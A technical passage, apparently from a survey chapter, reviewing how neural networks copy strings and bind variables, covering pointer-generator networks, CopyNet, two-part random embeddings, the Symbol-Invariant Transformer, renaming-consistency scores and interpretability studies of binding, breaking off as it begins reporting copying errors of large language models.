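A pure pointer can write only what the input contains, which is too restrictive for a task like summarising a news article. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, therefore combined pointing with an ordinary output table. Their pointer-generator network gives each word w the probability

P(w) = p_gen · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) · Σ aᵢ

Here P_vocab is the distribution from the ordinary output layer, aᵢ is the attention weight on source position i, and the sum covers all positions where w occurs. The number p_gen, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of generating and copying.

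For example, suppose the vocabulary holds only a to e, so P_vocab(f) is 0, and attention puts a weight of 0.95 on the f in "bfade". If p_gen is 0.1, f has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and the network writes it. If p_gen is 0.8, the probability of f is only 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, and any letter with more than about 0.24 in P_vocab is more probable than f, so the network can write the wrong letter even though its attention is almost entirely on f.

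The network learns to calculate p_gen from its current state, its latest input and the result of the attention lookup. This added only 1,153 parameters to a model with about 21.5 million. On an article about Muhammadu Buhari, the ordinary model, which has no pointer, began its summary with two unknown-word markers, while the pointer-generator wrote the name. The pointer-generator's average score for word overlap with the reference summaries was 36.4, compared with 31.3 for the ordinary model. Tripling the ordinary model's vocabulary to 150,000 words did not produce a similar gain, and its score fell slightly to 30.5.

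CopyNet, an earlier design from *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2016), scores every vocabulary item and every source position. A single softmax turns all these scores into probabilities, so the model needs no separate switch.

CopyNet also helps with copying the letter after f. A network without an embedding for f receives only an unknown-word marker as its latest input, which doesn't show where f was in the source. CopyNet adds to this input the vector it computed for f's position when it read the string. This vector contains information about location, so the network can learn to move one place to the right. Gu and colleagues found it hard to verify directly that trained networks do this, but they report that CopyNet could copy fairly long runs of words outside its vocabulary.

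The researchers also tested CopyNet on artificial rules. Each input contained fixed symbols and one or two variable parts, x and y, filled with 1 to 15 random symbols. The rule determined which parts the network had to copy into the output. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were exactly right.

| What to copy | No attention | Attention | CopyNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
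| x | 3.3 | 69.4 | 93.7 |
| x, twice | 1.5 | 22.3 | 98.3 |
| x but not y | 2.9 | 40.7 | 68.2 |
| x and y | 0.0 | 2.6 | 77.5 |

All the symbols came from the same vocabulary of 1,000, so this wasn't a test of unseen symbols. The results show that a pointer can make copying more accurate even when every symbol has a trained embedding. CopyNet still got more than a fifth of the outputs wrong when it had to copy both parts.

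A pointer network has to learn when to copy and where to point. The model in *Sequential Copying Networks* (2018) copies whole phrases, so it also has to learn where each phrase ends. Later work on summarization found problems with both when pointer networks copy and where they point. *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention* (Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan, 2019) found that pointer-generators copied most of the time, and attributed factual errors to attention moving wrongly between parts of the article. *Point-less* (Boutkan, 2019) suggests that the network comes to rely on the pointer early in training, which leaves its ordinary output layer undertrained.

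Copying too much is a fault in a summary, but not when the task is to repeat a string. The pointer does not solve the length problem, though. The network must still stop after the right number of b's in a long run, and if its attention shifts to the wrong position in a longer string, it will point to the wrong letter.

### Passing a vector through unchanged

A standard transformer has no pointer. When an attention head finds f, it multiplies f's embedding by two learned matrices, W_V and W_O, before passing it on. The theorem in the previous section shows that, with large embeddings, early training on a few symbols gives these matrices almost no ability to pass on a new one. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proposed replacing their product with

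W_V W_Oᵀ + bI

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and b is a single trainable number for each head. The head now adds b times f's own embedding to its output. If the embeddings are random vectors of length 1 with 1,000 dimensions, this adds b to the score for f, but typically only about 0.03b, positive or negative, to the score for any other letter. With b = 10, that is 10 compared with about 0.3.

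The network can learn a suitable b without any examples of f, because every familiar letter benefits from the same b and training on a to e raises it for f too. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that, for suitable learning rates, the loss on unseen symbols now falls at the start of training at a rate that doesn't vanish as the embeddings grow. Like their negative result, this proof covers only strings of one symbol and the start of training.

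The term bI can carry f from the source to the copy because it is inside an attention head, so it applies to the vector of whichever token the head attends to. The skip connections that transformers already have can't do this, because they add a token's vector to the output of a layer at the same position.

A similar change helps with matching. Adding aI to the product of the key and query matrices, where a is another trainable number, raises the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the dot product of their vectors. A token then tends to match other occurrences of itself, even if it never appeared in training. This could help a matching network find the letter after f. On several tasks with abstract symbols, the change reduced the training data needed by about a factor of ten.

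Boix-Adserà and colleagues also added both numbers to every head of GPT-2 and trained it from scratch on Wikipedia text. This gave the 117-million-parameter model 288 more parameters. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small collection of articles and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. The change therefore didn't harm ordinary language modelling, but the test didn't measure whether the model got better at copying new symbols.

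The method needs a distinct embedding for each new symbol. It can't help if the embedding table has no row for f, and it helps little if the rows for f and g have become nearly identical during training, because passing on the vector for f then gives g almost the same score as f.

### Renaming the training data

Random alpha-renaming avoids untrained rows by using every symbol in training. The researcher chooses a larger alphabet and randomly renames each string's letters every time the network trains on it. "badce" might become "qfxam" the first time and "kzbto" the next. With a table of 30 letters, each letter regularly occurs both as an input and as the right answer.

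Işık and colleagues used this method for the comparison model described at the start, which was for strings like "bfadec". It needs no change to the network, but the researcher has to choose the size of the alphabet before training. With an alphabet of 30 letters, a 31st would have no embedding. The network also learns a separate embedding for each letter, so it has to learn what a letter is 30 times. Işık and colleagues suggest that these embeddings may still carry differences between letters that should be interchangeable.

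### Embeddings with a random part

Işık and colleagues propose building each letter's embedding from two parts. The first is a learned vector shared by all letters, which identifies the token as a letter. The second is a random vector that differs from letter to letter, which lets the network distinguish them. Markers have their own learned vector in the first part and zeros in the second.

The table shows a tiny example with two learned dimensions and three random ones, before scaling. Each random entry is either 1 or −1.

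| Token | Learned part | Random part |
|---|---|---|
| end marker | 0.8, −0.6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| a | 0.6, 0.8 | 1, 1, −1 |
| b | 0.6, 0.8 | −1, 1, 1 |
| f | 0.6, 0.8 | 1, −1, 1 |

The full method scales each part to length 1, so that neither outweighs the other, and then scales the whole embedding to length 1. After this, the dot product of f with itself is 1, its dot product with a or b is 1/3, and its dot product with the end marker is 0. If the network's final vector equals the embedding of f, f gets the highest score.

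This works only if the input and output use the same table. With a separate output table, the row for f would have no connection to the random vector that represents f in the input. Işık and colleagues therefore use one table when the model reads the source, reads its own partial copy, and scores the next letter.

The program draws new random parts at every training step. At the next step, the letter a might have the random part −1, −1, 1, so the network has to learn a rule that doesn't depend on the particular numbers in a letter's vector. During testing, the program draws the vectors once and keeps them, because each letter's vector must stay the same while the network writes the copy.

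To add a new letter after training, the program draws another random vector. The number of learned parameters stays the same, but the length of the random part limits how many letters can have different vectors. Three entries of 1 or −1 allow 2³ = 8 letters, and six allow 64. Other versions also allow zeros or draw the entries from a normal distribution.

The copying model has to be trained from scratch with these embeddings, and someone has to specify which tokens are interchangeable. On one of the logic tasks described below, training took 13% longer than with ordinary embeddings and about as long as with random renaming.

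### How well the random embeddings copied

The clearest result comes from testing extra letters at familiar lengths. Işık and colleagues trained 27 models with two-part embeddings and tested them on strings with up to 30 different letters. Twenty of the models had a mean edit distance of 0.0, and the worst had 1.0. The method therefore usually handled extra letters when the strings were of familiar length. Işık and colleagues give no scores for random renaming in this experiment, so the two methods can't be compared here.

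When the training strings had only 5 to 10 letters, the models also had to handle strings longer than those they were trained on. The mean edit distances were 0.38 for two-part embeddings, 1.85 for random renaming and 4.93 for training on the full 30-letter alphabet, but this ranking is unreliable for the reasons given earlier.

The results were noisy. With all the scaling steps and the paper's special loss function, using 5, 6 or 8 random entries of 1 or −1 gave mean edit distances of 2.8, 0.4 and 7.5 on the validation strings. There is no obvious reason why 6 should work so much better than 5 or 8. Even the best model's mean edit distance on the test strings ranged from 0.25 to 0.55 over ten draws of the random vectors it received.

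The larger experiment used training strings of 20 to 80 characters. The two-part method had a mean edit distance of 0.0, and so did every baseline on the vocabulary it supported. The models were also larger, with six layers instead of two, so it isn't clear whether the improvement came from the longer training strings or the bigger network. Random renaming worked just as well here for an alphabet chosen in advance, but two-part embeddings can also accept more symbols after training.

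### Random vectors in a counting task

A study of counting supports the idea that learned embeddings make it harder for models to use new symbols. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, trained small transformers to count how often tokens occur in a sequence. The training sequences had 50 tokens drawn from a set of 32 numbers, and the tests included numbers outside that set.

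A transformer with ordinary learned embeddings failed completely on the new numbers. A second version, which used a fixed random vector for each number, generalised to the new ones, and its error stayed flat as the test vocabulary grew.

The ordinary table also gives unseen tokens random vectors, since its rows start out random. The difference is probably that training moves the rows for familiar tokens, and the rest of the network adapts to their new values. With fixed random vectors, a new token's vector looks much like those the network trained on. Two-part embeddings have the same advantage, and redrawing the vectors also keeps the network from adapting to one particular set.

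A third version represented each number by its numerical value, and it also generalised. This can't be done with letters, which have no meaningful numerical values.

Counting is easier than copying in one respect, because the network outputs a number and never has to write the new token. The study also shows that length is a separate problem, since the standard transformer's error rose sharply on sequences longer than 50 tokens even when every token was familiar.

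### One stream for each symbol

Random embeddings make a network more likely to treat all letters alike but don't guarantee it, and drawing different embeddings can change the output. The Symbol-Invariant Transformer (Işık and Li, 2026) guarantees that all letters are treated alike by giving them no individual embeddings.

The network processes several versions of the string in parallel, called streams, with one stream for each different letter. In the stream for b, every b has an embedding that means "this letter", and every other letter has a placeholder embedding that means "some other letter". The string "baffb" has three streams:

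| Stream | 1st letter | 2nd letter | 3rd letter | 4th letter | 5th letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | this | other | other | other | this |
| a | other | this | other | other | other |
| f | other | other | this | this | other |

All streams use the same weights, and the embedding table needs only two rows for letters, however many letters there are. Each marker has its own embedding, which is the same in every stream.

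Attention works as usual within each stream. Every stream can also attend to a combined version of the string, which lets the streams exchange information. The combined version uses the vector from a letter's own stream at that letter's position, and the average over all streams at each marker's position.

To choose the next output, the network scores f by comparing the final vector in the f stream with the "this letter" embedding. It scores a and b the same way, each from its own stream. For a marker, it averages the scores from all the streams. To output f after copying "ba", the network should produce a vector close to "this letter" in the f stream and vectors unlike it in the a and b streams. It never has to produce a vector specific to f, so it doesn't need a trained output row for f.

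Renaming the letters changes only the labels on the streams. If f becomes g throughout the string, the g stream contains what the f stream contained before, and the shared weights perform the same calculation. If a and b swap, their streams swap too, but the combined version stays the same because an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Işık and Li prove that renaming letters in the input always renames them the same way in the output and changes nothing else, apart from tiny rounding differences.

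The theorem guarantees only that the network treats a string and its renamings alike. If a network trained on the letters a to e copies "bcade" correctly, it must also copy "bfade" correctly, because one string is a renaming of the other. But "bfadec" has six different letters, so it needs a sixth stream, which no training string required. The network can run with six streams, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will copy the string correctly.

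In the larger copying test, the model handled extra streams without errors. That test is too easy to rank the methods, so Işık and Li compared them on two harder tasks.

### Logic problems with more symbols

Both tasks use letters to represent propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. In the first task, the model receives a propositional logic formula and has to find truth values that satisfy it. For "a or b", setting a to true is enough. The second task uses linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next" and "until", and the model has to describe a sequence of events that satisfies the formula. The letters are interchangeable in both tasks. The models trained on formulas with at most five propositions and 35 symbols, and the tests went up to ten propositions and 50 symbols.

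The Symbol-Invariant Transformer solved 95.05% of the propositional logic test problems, compared with the 77.70% that Işık and colleagues had reported for two-part embeddings on the same test. It also did better than a standard transformer whose training data included formulas with all ten propositions, so its advantage wasn't limited to accepting new symbols.

On temporal logic, it solved 90.47%, about the same as the other methods. Işık and colleagues had found that two-part embeddings did considerably better than random renaming on this task. Işık and Li then noticed that the training data contained only one formula with no propositions and relatively few with one. The renaming model had failed on almost all test formulas without propositions. After they added more such examples and retrained the models, the scores were close. Part of the two-part embeddings' original advantage may therefore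 have come from this gap in the data.

The streams need to exchange information when the answer depends on how the propositions relate to each other. Without the combined version of the string, accuracy on propositional logic fell to 72.35%, while accuracy on temporal logic fell only to 84.13%. The model also has to match each output stream with the input stream for the same letter. When Işık and Li replaced this connection with one to the combined version, accuracy on the two tasks fell to 28.51% and 20.93%.

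GPT-5.2, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, solved 99.49% of the propositional problems and 81.45% of the temporal ones in a smaller sample. It averaged 37 seconds per temporal problem, while the small model took milliseconds per propositional problem. When the small model produced 25 candidate answers per propositional problem, at least one was correct 99.54% of the time. This is useful because a program can quickly check which candidates satisfy the formula.

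### Cost and limits of the streams

Standard attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows as L² for a string of length L. With S streams, it grows as S × L². If every letter in the string is different, S equals L and the number grows as L³. A string of 30 different letters then needs about 27,000 comparisons per layer and head instead of 900.

Time and memory use were still manageable with ten propositions. The average time for a propositional problem increased from 3.38 to 5.13 milliseconds as the number of propositions rose to ten. On temporal logic, memory use rose from 1.9 gigabytes with five propositions to 3.9 gigabytes with ten, compared with about 3.2 gigabytes for a standard model with ten. Işık and Li warn that time and memory use would be prohibitive for programs or proofs with hundreds of variables.

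Işık and Li converted small transformers that they had already trained on the logic tasks to the new design. They used the embedding of a as "this letter" and that of b as "some other letter", then trained the models further. After one pass through the training data, the converted models solved 70.11% of the propositional problems and 85.91% of the temporal ones. Training the same design from scratch gave 72.35% and 84.13%. The converted models did much worse on propositional logic than the full design because they had no combined version of the string.

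The model also can't write a letter that isn't in the input, because it creates its streams from the input's letters. A model with two-part embeddings can write any letter in its table, but a pure pointer network has the same limit as this model. This limit doesn't matter for copying, but it rules out tasks such as writing a program that needs new variable names. Işık and Li suggest keeping some spare streams for new symbols, but they have not yet tested this.

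## Do trained models bind variables or match memorised patterns?

The short copying program described at the start works for any symbols because it binds variables. Its variables are places in memory, and the symbols are their temporary values. The Symbol-Invariant Transformer is designed to treat all symbols alike, but a standard network is not, so if it binds variables, it must have learned to do so in training.

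Correct copying doesn't show that a model has learned to bind variables. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks to copy lists of one to six capital letters. The networks saw only 50,000 of the roughly 321 million possible lists in training, yet they copied new lists almost perfectly, so they can't have memorised whole lists. However, there are only 6 × 26 = 156 ways to put a letter in a place, and 50,000 lists are enough to cover them all. A network could learn a separate, unrelated code for each of the 156, much as Bowers and colleagues argued that the serial-recall network had done. It would then copy every list without having any general way to tie a letter to a place.

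Binding makes predictions that a stock of memorised patterns does not:

- One rule works for any value, including a value that never had that role in training.
- Renaming the symbols changes the names in the answer and nothing else.
- Replacing the value in one internal "slot" changes the part of the answer that depends on it and leaves the rest alone.

A network can satisfy some of these and fail others. An induction head, which finds the letter just written in the input string and copies the one after it, can treat all letters alike and so pass a renaming test, but it lacks slots that a researcher can refill one at a time. Suppose a network with such a head is copying "badce", and a researcher changes the stored d to f after the first layer has recorded that d comes before c. The network writes "baf", then searches for the letter that followed f and finds no match. A network that copies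 by position does have such slots and would write "bafce", though both networks copy the original string correctly.

### Measuring consistency under renaming

Işık and colleagues introduced a score called alpha-covariance for the renaming prediction. The researcher takes one problem, makes a set P of renamed versions, runs the model on each, and translates the answers back into the original names. If U is the set of distinct answers that remain, the score is

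1 − (|U| − 1)/(|P| − 1)

For example, there are six ways to rename the letters of "bad" using the same three letters, including leaving them unchanged. Suppose a model copies five of the six resulting strings correctly but writes "bda" as "bdd". Reversing the renamings turns "bdd" into "baa" and the other five answers into "bad". The six renamings therefore produce two distinct answers, so the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. A score of 1 means that renaming made no difference, and 0 means that every renaming led to a different answer.

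The score counts distinct answers, not how often each occurs. If the model had given "baa" for three of the six versions, it would still score 0.8. The score also depends on the number of renamings, so two distinct answers among 120 renamings give 0.992.

Alpha-covariance also doesn't measure whether the answers are right. A model that always leaves out the last letter scores 1. In copying, each string has only one correct answer, so a model that copies every renamed version correctly must score 1. On problems with several correct answers, a model can answer every renamed version correctly and still score below 1.

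### Training with names in a fixed order

Işık and colleagues tested how much a standard model relies on names by changing the training data for the temporal-logic task, in which a model describes a sequence of events that satisfies a formula. They renamed the propositions in each training example so that the names always first appeared in the answer in the same order, for example a, then b, then c. The renaming didn't change the logic of the problems. Işık and Li later repeated the experiment with the Symbol-Invariant Transformer. The table shows accuracy on the test problems, and alpha-covariance on problems with five propositions.

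| Model | Order of names in training | Correct answers (%) | Alpha-covariance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | varied | 98.2 | 91.8 |
| Standard | fixed | 34.1 | 40.9 |
| Random renaming | fixed | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| Two-part embeddings | fixed | 95.9 | 98.3 |
| Symbol-Invariant Transformer | fixed | 98.2 | 100.0 |

The standard model had learned to rely on the order of the names, which helped in training but misled it in the test. The same thing happened on propositional logic, where its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 41.6%, while the other three models scored between 93% and 98%.

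The models that held up were already kept from relying on the fixed order by their training or design, so they did not have to discover that names are interchangeable. The experiment shows that a standard network learns to ignore names only as far as its training data require. It was fairly consistent when the names varied.

Models are also less consistent outside their training range. Işık and colleagues measured consistency on longer formulas with up to ten propositions, using 120 random renamings of each. On temporal-logic problems with ten propositions, two-part embeddings scored 28.3% and random renaming scored 25.6%. A standard model trained on ten propositions scored 28.4%.

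### Correct answers that change with the names

GPT-5.2 solved 99.7% of the propositional-logic problems in Işık and Li's test. Its alpha-covariance, which measures how consistent its answers are when the propositions are renamed, was 43% on problems with three propositions, 30% with four and only 1% with five. Five names can be assigned to five propositions in 120 ways, so each of those problems has 120 versions. A score of 1% means that GPT-5.2 gave about 119 different answers to them on average, after the names were translated back.

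Nearly all of these answers can be right, because most formulas have many solutions. Suppose a model solves "a or b" by always setting the alphabetically first proposition to true, so it answers "a is true". If a and b swap names, the formula becomes "b or a" and the model again answers "a is true", which translates back to "b is true" under the original names. Both answers are correct, but they differ, so the alpha-covariance over these two versions is 0. Only 26% of GPT-5.2's answers were identical to the reference solution, compared with 58% for a small standard transformer that solved fewer problems.

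The low score therefore shows that GPT-5.2's choice of solution was unstable, not that it misunderstood the formulas. Some of the variation may not come from the names, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Repeating each problem with the names unchanged would show how much the answers vary anyway.

Llama 3.2, a much smaller model with 3 billion parameters, shows the opposite combination. It solved only 24% of the temporal-logic problems, but its alpha-covariance was between 62% and 68%. Measuring how often a renaming turns a correct answer into a wrong one is more useful than alpha-covariance for finding out whether names affect a model's competence on tasks like these.

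### Replacing one letter inside a copying network

McCoy and colleagues looked for slots directly in their copying networks. They used a 1990 proposal by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, for how vectors could represent structure. Each letter has a vector f and each place has a vector r. Multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r gives a grid of numbers, written f ⊗ r, that stands for that letter in that place. The code for the whole list is the sum of these grids, followed by a linear transformation:

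W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The researchers fitted this formula to the vectors inside the trained networks, then fed its output to the part that writes the copy. When the formula numbered positions from both ends of the list, the networks still copied more than 99% of lists correctly on average. A version without positions did badly.

The formula also implies a way to edit a list. To turn QMZ into QMU, the researcher subtracts the code for "Z in third place" from the network's vector and adds the code for "U in third place". After such edits, the networks wrote the edited list almost every time. The test covered multi-layer perceptrons, recurrent networks and a transformer that had to store the whole list in one vector. It left out standard transformers, which store each letter in its own vector, so an edit would replace that whole vector.

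To rule out the possibility that the networks used 156 unrelated codes, one for each combination of letter and place, McCoy and colleagues refitted the formula without certain combinations, such as C in third place. If the codes were unrelated, the codes for C in other places would not help predict the missing one. The best strategy would then be to assign the leftover letters to the leftover places at random, which succeeds one time in six with three letters. The formula did much better than this for the copying networks, so they must represent letters and places systematically.

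However, the networks themselves had trained on every combination of letter and position, so the experiment shows how they organise familiar combinations but not whether they could handle a new one. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce systematic codes only for the combinations it includes. If so, a network could have all the structure that binding requires and still fail on a familiar letter in a new position.

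### How one transformer learned to follow assignments

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied how binding develops during training. They trained a 12-layer transformer on programs with 16 lines that each set a variable to a digit or to another variable, followed by a line naming the variable whose value the model must give. If the program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, then z is 8. The model had to follow up to four assignments and ignore the rest.

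It learned in stages, and five further runs with different random seeds followed a similar course:

1. For the first 800 steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time.
2. Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, because it had learned to pick the digit on the first or second line. The first line always contains a digit, since there is no earlier variable to refer to, and long chains of assignments often start there.
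3. Much later, it learned to follow the assignments, and its accuracy eventually passed 99.9%.

At the second stage, the model gave the right answer for more than half of the programs without tracking any variable, which is another reason to distrust accuracy as evidence that a model binds variables.

Wu and colleagues tested the final model by changing the digit at the start of a chain and copying vectors from the altered run into the original one, one location at a time. If this changed the answer to the new digit, that location carried the value. In most programs, the value moved through the layers from one assignment in the chain to the next. They also found that a few directions in the vectors encoded digits and others encoded variable names. Swapping only the digit directions had the predicted effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%.

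The model kept using the old shortcut alongside the new method. When the answer was on the first line, an early layer usually moved the digit straight to the end of the program. This affected how well the model generalised. It could follow chains of up to 13 assignments if the answer was not on the first two lines. But if the answer was on the first line, its accuracy fell sharply on programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. A single model can therefore bind variables on some inputs and match a pattern on others.

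Wu and colleagues also trained a model on data that left out 10% of the possible pairs of variable and digit, and it handled the missing pairs about as well as the rest. This is better evidence than the copying networks provide that a model can apply one rule to any value, although the model had seen every letter and digit in training.

### Binding vectors in language models

Large language models train on text that nobody designed to teach binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave them short passages in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked where each person lives. They proposed that the model attaches a label to each pair and finds the answer by looking for the country with the same label as the person. The vector for country a in pair k would then be a simple sum:

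f(a) + b(k)

Here f(a) represents the country and b(k) the label. Averaging over many passages gives the difference between the labels of the two pairs. Adding this difference to the vector for France and subtracting it from the vector for Thailand swaps the countries' labels, so the model should place Alice in Bangkok.

This happened in LLaMA-30B, whose accuracy on the original facts fell from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. Exchanging the people's labels had almost the same effect, and exchanging both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%. Adding random vectors of the same length had little effect. Labels taken from other tasks also often worked. In passages with three pairs, where guessing would give 33% accuracy, labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%.

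The labels differ in some ways from a programmer's variables. Two memory addresses in a computer are either the same or different, but labels can be nearly the same, and the model confused the pairs when Feng and Steinhardt moved two labels close together. The smaller models they tested did not use the labels reliably, and even the larger ones used another mechanism for one question-answering task.

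McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a short program with two functions and two lists named x and y, and had it predict the output. When they edited the model's internal vectors to move a letter from one list to the other, the output changed correctly in 95% of cases. Edits that changed which list the function used worked in 96%. Across 31 kinds of edits in arithmetic, logic, code and language, the average success rate was 90.3%. The functions and lists had the same names in every program, so these tests don't show what happens when the names change.

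### Roles that do not depend on the token

A model might also represent a role separately from the token that fills it. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for this in Llama3-70B. The model was given two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made of random tokens, and had to finish a third. In "c f c, m k m, p t", for example, the answer is p. The model was right 95% of the time.

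The researchers compared examples such as "c f c" and "f c c". Both end in c, but the last c repeats the first token in "c f c" and the second in "f c c". Transplanting the model's activity at the last c from one prompt to the other therefore changes only the token's role. If the model then switches to the other pattern, the transplanted activity must encode the role. In a second test, they kept the pattern and swapped the tokens the model had to choose between.

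Together, these tests picked out three groups of attention heads:

- Heads in early layers represent each token by its role, A or B.
- Heads in middle layers predict the role that comes next.
- Heads in late layers fetch the token that has that role in the unfinished example.

Yang and colleagues found that the heads in the middle group are distinct from ordinary induction heads, so the model uses different heads to continue a sequence of tokens and to continue an abstract pattern. A language model that copies "badce" by matching tokens may be able to represent roles but not use that ability for copying.

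In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on a similar task to find out when such roles develop. They computed the average vector at the end of ABA examples and at the end of ABB examples, then replaced one with the other. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to the other pattern's answer.

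With two patterns, the flip rate when the model first reached 95% accuracy was 5% for a vocabulary of 100 tokens and close to 100% for 500 or more. With ten patterns and 100 tokens, it was 95%. The models trained on two patterns and a small vocabulary had found a solution that worked on new examples without using these roles. When Li and Webb kept training them long after they had mastered the task, the flip rate eventually rose sharply.

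Another experiment restricted some or all tokens to a single role in training, either A or B. When all tokens were restricted, models still scored almost perfectly on examples like those in training, but the flip rate was close to zero. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, such a model failed when the tokens swapped roles in the test, while models with larger vocabularies passed. As in the renamed-data experiment, a regularity in the names gave the network an alternative to the general rule.

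Li and Webb found the same signs of binding in multi-layer perceptrons, which have no attention. They conclude that varied data matter more than network design. The tokens in the role-exchange test were familiar and only their roles were new, so the result is consistent with Boix-Adserà and colleagues' proof that plain fully connected networks fail on unseen symbols.

### Position and content in a word-repeating network

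*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of copying in which an LSTM receives a word as a series of phonemes, or speech sounds, and repeats it. After training on 30,000 English words, the network could also repeat 97% of invented words that follow English sound patterns. It had to store both the sounds and their order in one state, since "gum" and "mug" contain the same sounds.

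The earlier "onion" hypothesis holds that a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its length encodes the position, with earlier symbols stored as longer vectors. Momeni and colleagues found that the vectors did get shorter through the word. But they also found an arrangement they call a spiral, in which the direction for a given sound turns from one position to the next, until the vectors for that sound at distant positions are nearly at right angles.

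The two accounts were compared by editing the network's state to replace one sound and checking whether the network said the intended word. When the edit turned a real word into an invented one, the spiral formula worked in 72% of cases and the onion formula in 63%. When it turned an invented word into a real one, they worked in 93% and 90%. Treating each position as a separate slot worked in at most 23% of cases, so this network had no slots in the literal sense.

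Edits also worked better when the resulting word contained only three-sound sequences that had occurred in training. Excluding words with unseen sequences raised the spiral formula's accuracy from 72% to 87%. The network could repeat all the test words when it received them as normal input, so the errors came from the edit. In a pure symbol system, replacing one sound would work equally well whatever the neighbouring sounds were.

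Momeni and colleagues also examined recordings from electrodes in the auditory cortex of people listening to sentences. Later in a word, brain activity changed less from one sound to the next, as both accounts predict. The data were too limited to test for the rotation that distinguishes the spiral.

### Renamed identifiers in code

Programs are a natural place to test the effect of renaming variables, since it doesn't change what they compute. According to Işık and Li, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska found in 2026 that language models' performance on coding tasks drops by up to 70% after edits that preserve a program's meaning. Renaming variables was one of several kinds of edit, so this maximum doesn't show the typical effect of renaming alone. Işık and Li also cite three earlier studies that looked at renaming more closely and consistently found significant drops. One of them, *The Larger They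 Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), concerns swapped identifiers in Python.

Işık and Li take these results as evidence that language models rely heavily on naming patterns. That is probably right, but a model that relies on names may still be able to bind variables. Names in code often carry information, like those of the electricity and water bills mentioned earlier. Renaming a variable from total to x7 removes a clue, and renaming it to average supplies a false one, so a model could bind each name to its value correctly and still do worse after the renaming.

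They also argue that data augmentation can't fix the problem and that only a change of architecture will. In their own results, though, random renaming during training raised a standard transformer's alpha-covariance on temporal logic to 98.9%, although only the Symbol-Invariant Transformer reached 100% and could guarantee it.

### Symbolic and connectionist readings

On the symbolic reading, a network that handles variables reliably must have built a symbol system out of its vectors. The label swaps in LLaMA and the edits to programs in GPT-OSS support this reading, because the models respond much as if someone had changed the contents of a memory location. Marcus held a version of this view and expected that the symbol system would have to be built into the network. If the symbolic reading of the newer results is correct, he was right that networks need such a system, but they can sometimes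 learn it through training.

On the connectionist reading, these symbols are a rough summary of learned statistics. Four findings support this reading, because a true symbol system would show none of them: the collapse when names came in a fixed order in training, the surviving first-line shortcut, the confusion between neighbouring labels, and the edits that failed when they produced unusual sounds.

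McCoy and colleagues defend an intermediate position that Smolensky named limitivism, which holds that networks approach a symbol system without quite becoming one. In one experiment, a separate network reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from vectors inside GPT-OSS, and 96% from versions of those vectors that followed the role-and-filler formula precisely. McCoy and colleagues infer that the formula captures a real structure that GPT-OSS implements with some noise. However, the experiment shows only that the structure is present in the vectors, because the separate network, not GPT-OSS, used it to reconstruct the sentences. The edits to GPT-OSS are stronger evidence that the model relies on such structure.

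Most existing experiments are consistent with more than one interpretation because they test familiar symbols in familiar roles. Three kinds of experiment would distinguish these interpretations better.

One test is to withhold combinations of letter and place when training the network, and not only when fitting the formula that describes it. For example, a copying network could train on lists that never have C in third place. If it binds letters to places, it should still be able to copy lists with C in third place, and replacing the third letter with C inside the network should work as well as any other edit. If it has learned each combination separately, both should fail. If the edit works but ordinary copying fails, that would mean the network has slots for letters but can't fill them properly by itself.

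For code, researchers could swap the variable names in programs where those names are already arbitrary, such as x1 and x2. The swap removes no helpful clue, so a consistent fall in accuracy would be strong evidence that the model depends on particular names. Measuring how the fall changes with model size and further training would also test limitivism, the view that such departures from symbolic behaviour should shrink.

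The strictest test for copying would use a letter that training never included. An untrained output row could spoil the result, so the network could use two-part embeddings, which give a new letter a usable vector. The researcher would then replace the d in "badce" with the new letter, f, inside the network. A network with real slots should write "bafce" as reliably as it would with any letter it trained on.

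## How well large language models copy

In 2026, leading language models could copy random letters almost perfectly but often failed on repetitive text. Two groups tested overlapping sets of models.

| | Wen and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| Models | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.5 |
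| Reasoning before the answer | low for Gemini; off for DeepSeek and Qwen | none and medium for GPT-5.5; low and medium for Gemini; off for DeepSeek and Qwen |
| Material | strings of two symbols; lists of numbers | strings of lowercase letters |
| Lengths | 128 to about 4,000 symbols; 200 to 500 numbers | 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 letters |

### Errors on repetitive strings

Wen and colleagues ran their tests between 11 and 14 June 2026. Some of their two-symbol strings came from repeated doubling. In others, 95% of the symbols were the letter a, so runs of a's averaged 20 letters.

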